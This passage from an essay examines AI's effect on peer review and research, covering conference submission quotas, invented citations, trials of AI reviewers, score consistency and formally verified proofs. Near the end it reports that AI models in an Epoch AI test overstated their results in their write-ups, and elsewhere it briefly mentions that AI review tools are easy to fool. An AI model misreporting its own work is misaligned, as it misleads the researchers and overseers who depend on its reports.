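The second quota is likely to matter more. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions, or 3,900 papers, had no author on the reviewing committee. Some of those authors may have been qualified to review but didn't serve, so this group doesn't exactly match the one the new quota covers. Two-fifths of these papers had authors who had submitted several such papers. ICLR says it desk-rejected a quarter of the group, which would be about 980 papers. That is more than the 779 desk rejections it reported for the whole conference, so these rounded shares can only be approximate.

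Among papers that went on to full review, ICLR accepted those with no author on the committee at about half the rate of those with one. If ICLR's percentages are close, the rates were around one in six and nearly one in three. The papers with no author on the committee received more than 11,000 reviews, and their authors wrote none. About 450 of these papers were still accepted, and the chairs call many of them excellent. A limit of one paper each lets these authors keep submitting while reducing the number of reviews they can use.

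Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper quota in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs say they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high because a lower one at short notice could have hurt junior researchers, who often can't control which papers the head of their laboratory joins.

This quota also limits gift authorship, the practice of naming someone as an author who did none of the work. Newcomers can escape the one-paper limit by adding a qualified researcher in this way. ICLR's chairs admit that they have created an incentive for it, and ask people to report any offers of gift authorship. One qualified researcher could lend their name to 20 papers, which would need about 78 reviews at last year's rate, but would owe only six reviews themselves.

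ICLR reveals who wrote each paper after the decisions, even if it was rejected, so anyone who puts their name on bad work risks public embarrassment. That may deter established researchers more than newcomers, because they have reputations to lose. The quotas also don't limit the total number of submissions, which appears to have more than doubled for ICLR 2027 despite them, based on the unofficial count.

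Journals have begun to set limits too. TMLR has an annual quota, and Cutts links to a pilot cap at the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*. TMLR's editor also interviewed authors about ten submissions headed for desk rejection. Unlike a quota, an interview can show whether authors understand their own paper, but no editor could hold one for every doubtful submission to a large conference.

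### Invented references and disclosure

Quotas apply equally to careful and careless papers, but checking for invented references can identify some of the careless ones. An LLM produces text that is likely in context, so it can cite a paper that doesn't exist, with believable authors, title and year. Software can search publication databases for each reference without understanding the research.

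For its 2026 conference, ICLR used software to find suspect references and then had at least three people check them. The human check is necessary because a real source can be hard to find if the citation misspells its title or if it is an old thesis that no database covers. If each checker mistook one real reference in 20 for a fake, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong about the same real reference only once in 8,000 cases. The true rate would be higher, because a source that one person can't find is probably hard for the others to find too.

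Reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 missed similar references. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 of them in about 50 accepted papers, around 1% of the total. GPTZero had a product to promote, but anyone can check its finding by searching for the cited papers, which is easier than verifying a claim that a text sounds like AI.

An invented reference is strong evidence that the authors didn't check their work, but weaker evidence that their main result is wrong, because a false citation in a list of related work doesn't alter a proof or an experiment. Dietterich's view that nothing in such a paper deserves trust makes sense for arXiv, where moderators have no time to investigate further. A conference that already has three or four reviews of the paper can use them to judge it. In either case, a reference list with no invented entries proves little,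 since authors can run the same checking software before they submit.

Publishers are also receiving many more submissions. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) cites a Forbes report that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT came out. Large publishers such as Springer Nature and Elsevier refuse to list an AI tool as an author. They hold the human authors responsible for everything in a paper and ask them to disclose substantial use of AI, but not routine grammar correction. University presses set out their own requirements in a charter in November 2026. ICLR now requires a statement on AI use in every submission and doesn't count it towards the page limit.

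Disclosure shows reviewers what to check more closely, such as LLM-generated code or literature summaries, but it depends on authors being honest. A publisher can act when undeclared AI text contains an invented reference or a leftover remark from the LLM. Without such signs, the publisher has little basis for acting, because AI detectors provide only weak evidence about any single document.

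## Whether the capacity to check research limits what AI can contribute

Submission caps ration reviewers' time but don't create more of it. If AI multiplies the production of papers but not their checking, then checking limits how fast research can advance. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, argues that there are "simply not enough human reviewers to handle the surge" without a dip in quality. Hullman reports that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days.

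Others think the shortage is temporary, because AI can both write and review papers. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard make the strongest version of this case in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They conclude that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

### What slow checking does to speed and trust

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the size of the limit. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

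1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose producing a paper takes 90% of the work and checking it takes 10%. If AI makes production 100 times faster, the whole process speeds up by 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9-fold. Even instant production would raise this to 10-fold. If production were 100 times faster and checking twice as fast, the gain would be about 17-fold.

The 9-fold gain also requires people to move from writing to checking. A paper that used to take 100 hours now takes 10.9, and 10 of those are checking, so researchers would have to spend 92% of their time checking. If they still spent only 10% of their time on it, they would check no more papers than before. Reviewing is mostly unpaid, so few people have a reason to switch.

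Slow checking can also make accepted papers less trustworthy. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. The table shows what happens to 100 submissions when fewer are sound, and then when overworked reviewers also become less accurate.

| Sound submissions | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Sound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
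| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 10, with reviewers accepting 70% of sound and 30% of unsound papers | 7 | 27 | 21% |

The reviewers in the second row are as good as those in the first. To bring the share of accepted papers that are sound back to 80%, they would have to accept only about 2% of unsound papers instead of 20%. The third row shows the start of what Hullman and others call the "review death spiral". Noisier reviewing gives authors more reason to submit sloppy papers, since these might be accepted by chance, and those papers add to the reviewers' load.

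These percentages are illustrative, and the real share of sound submissions is unknown. But some papers now reach a journal before even their authors have checked them. Most of the authors TMLR's editor interviewed couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editor had picked weak papers, so the interviews don't show how common this is among all submissions.

### AI reviews at AAAI and TMLR

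In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), looked separately for problems in a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, with credits donated by OpenAI.

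The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and gave more unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

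Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews were AI-generated, so enthusiasm or suspicion could have affected the ratings. Respondents also judged how good a review seemed, and nobody verified each claim in it.

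AAAI's pilot showed that AI reviewing is cheap, but not that it relieves the shortage of reviewers. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer, and only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. To save reviewers' time, a conference would have to let AI take over some of their work, which AAAI did not try.

TMLR has divided the work more explicitly. In July 2026, it began an experiment in which every submission gets the usual human reviews plus one AI review. The AI review assesses only soundness, which is roughly what ICLR's chairs call correctness, and not significance.

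### How good the criticisms are

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper.

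That comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it was. The researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper, and it averaged about four, while the average human review had nearly nine. If the scores are read as the share of criticisms that were good, a human review of average length would contain about four good ones and an AI review two or three. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, and they tended to lose track of long papers and misunderstand the conventions of a subfield. But about a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human had raised. The researchers call AI reviewers "complements to, not substitutes for" human ones.

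King and Worthington used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a more favourable result. They compared its reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well for detailed comments. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews and contained no invented sources. GPT-5.5 judged most of the comparisons. Because AI judges may prefer AI prose, the researchers also rewrote human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample blind. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases.

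The Harvard service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft and tells them not to focus on whether it meets a journal's standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence about feedback but much weaker evidence about deciding what to publish. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether papers improved after revision. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do the job of improving papers but thinks the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

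AI can also do checks that human reviewers rarely have time for. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. Someone still has to confirm whether these concerns are errors, but that is much faster than redoing the calculations for all 111 papers.

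### How consistent the verdicts are

Human peer review sets a low standard for consistency. The results of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment imply that each of the two committees accepted about 23% of the papers they shared. If they had picked papers at random at that rate, each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices. They actually rejected about half, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

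Individual reviewers' scores are even noisier. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) estimate the reliability of a single ICLR 2025 reviewer's score at 0.327, where 1 would mean that scores vary only because the papers differ. Averaging the scores from the roughly four reviewers each paper receives raises the reliability to 0.663.

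AI reviewers can give the same paper different scores when they review it more than once. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. This measure is strict, because a single different score in ten runs counts as a failure. If each run had a 94.5% chance of giving the model's usual score, all ten would match for about 57% of papers. For at least 91.5% of papers, the scores stayed within one point across all ten runs.

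Changing the model matters much more. In November 2026, before ICLR 2027 had made any decisions, Guo had 20 models review its submissions (*Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an accepting score to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, did so for only 10%, and no paper went from a rejecting score to an accepting one. Two versions of Gemini gave accepting scores to 68% and 15% of 60 papers. A conference that rejected papers below a fixed AI score could drastically change its standards just by updating the model.

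The models' rankings of papers are more reliable than their scores. The two Opus versions' rankings of another 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Guo also compared the models' rankings with the average rating of two human reviewers. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to +0.42, so the model may be no better than one human reviewer, but it is unlikely to be much worse. Some of the human reviewers may have used an LLM, as many did at ICML, which could inflate the model's agreement with them.

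The models were less impressive at judging significance. Guo gave them papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 16 of 20 low enough to reject. It gives nearly all papers low scores, but it also didn't rank the award papers above ordinary submissions. The median for both groups was at about the 56th percentile. Gemini 4 Argon did better, placing award papers at the 77th percentile and ordinary ones at the 58th. Guo recommends using LLMs to find possible problems and rank papers, and leaving people to decide how much each problem matters.

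Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding human ones, because the AIs make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, *n* judges are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to about two independent judges, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. In the *Nature* study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

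Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say automated review must at least preserve the variety of expert opinion and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. In their tests, AI reviewers did neither. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, also reports that authors can manipulate such tools. Some of the models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better, but Guo's results suggest that a venue can't assume this and would have to test each new version. The objection is strongest against letting AI decide which papers to accept, and much weaker against using it to list possible errors for a human to confirm.

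### Checking research without peer review

Some research can be shown to be correct without a reviewer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 17 million lines, it was too long for any committee to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

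Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people must confirm that the definitions mean what they are supposed to mean. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and uses standard concepts. It is harder for the proof OpenAI released on 26 October. That proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked it too, but experts still had to judge whether its definitions captured the theory physicists mean.

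A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. A good reviewer can detect missing credit that Lean can't.

Formal proof can therefore check most of what makes a mathematical result correct, but not whether the result is significant. Mathematicians had long agreed that the problems behind these two results were important, so nobody had to make that judgment. If an AI produced thousands of correct theorems that nobody had asked for, someone would still have to find the interesting ones. ICLR's chairs think current AI systems are bad at choosing research questions, even when their answers are correct. Lean also can't verify the experiments that most machine-learning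 papers report.

AI companies can check many experimental results by using them. To test a new training method, an engineer can train two small models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one using the old method and one using the new, and compare them on problems neither has seen. If the new method works better, the engineer repeats the comparison with larger models, and the company can then use the method in its next product. The company never has to publish a paper, and its competitors may not learn why the product improved.

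This kind of testing can settle whether a result is important as well as whether it is correct, since a company cares about a training method mainly because it makes models better or cheaper. It works only when the goal is easy to measure, and a gain in small models can disappear in large ones. The experiments take computing power and time, so they can become a bottleneck too. But a shortage of conference reviewers does not necessarily slow a company's work on its own models, even if it slows public research.

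### Where AI research still falls short

AI can fall short even where its ideas are easy to check, which suggests that checking isn't the main limit on what it can contribute. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments to test their ideas, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Peer review played no part in this failure, because the models could measure how well each idea worked without it.

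Their write-ups also overstated the results, which could have misled a reader without access to the experiments. Weak research and scarce checking thus make each other worse. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar finding in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the judges were experts who knew the problems well, and few conference submissions get such reviewers.

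Both tests suggest that AI has sped up some parts of producing research much more than others. Suppose that coding and writing take 60% of the work, choosing questions and interpreting results take 30%, and checking takes 10%. If AI makes only coding and writing 100 times faster, the overall gain is about 2.5-fold. Making checking instant as well would raise the gain to only about 3.3-fold. If AI instead made everything except checking 100 times faster, the gain would be about 9-fold.
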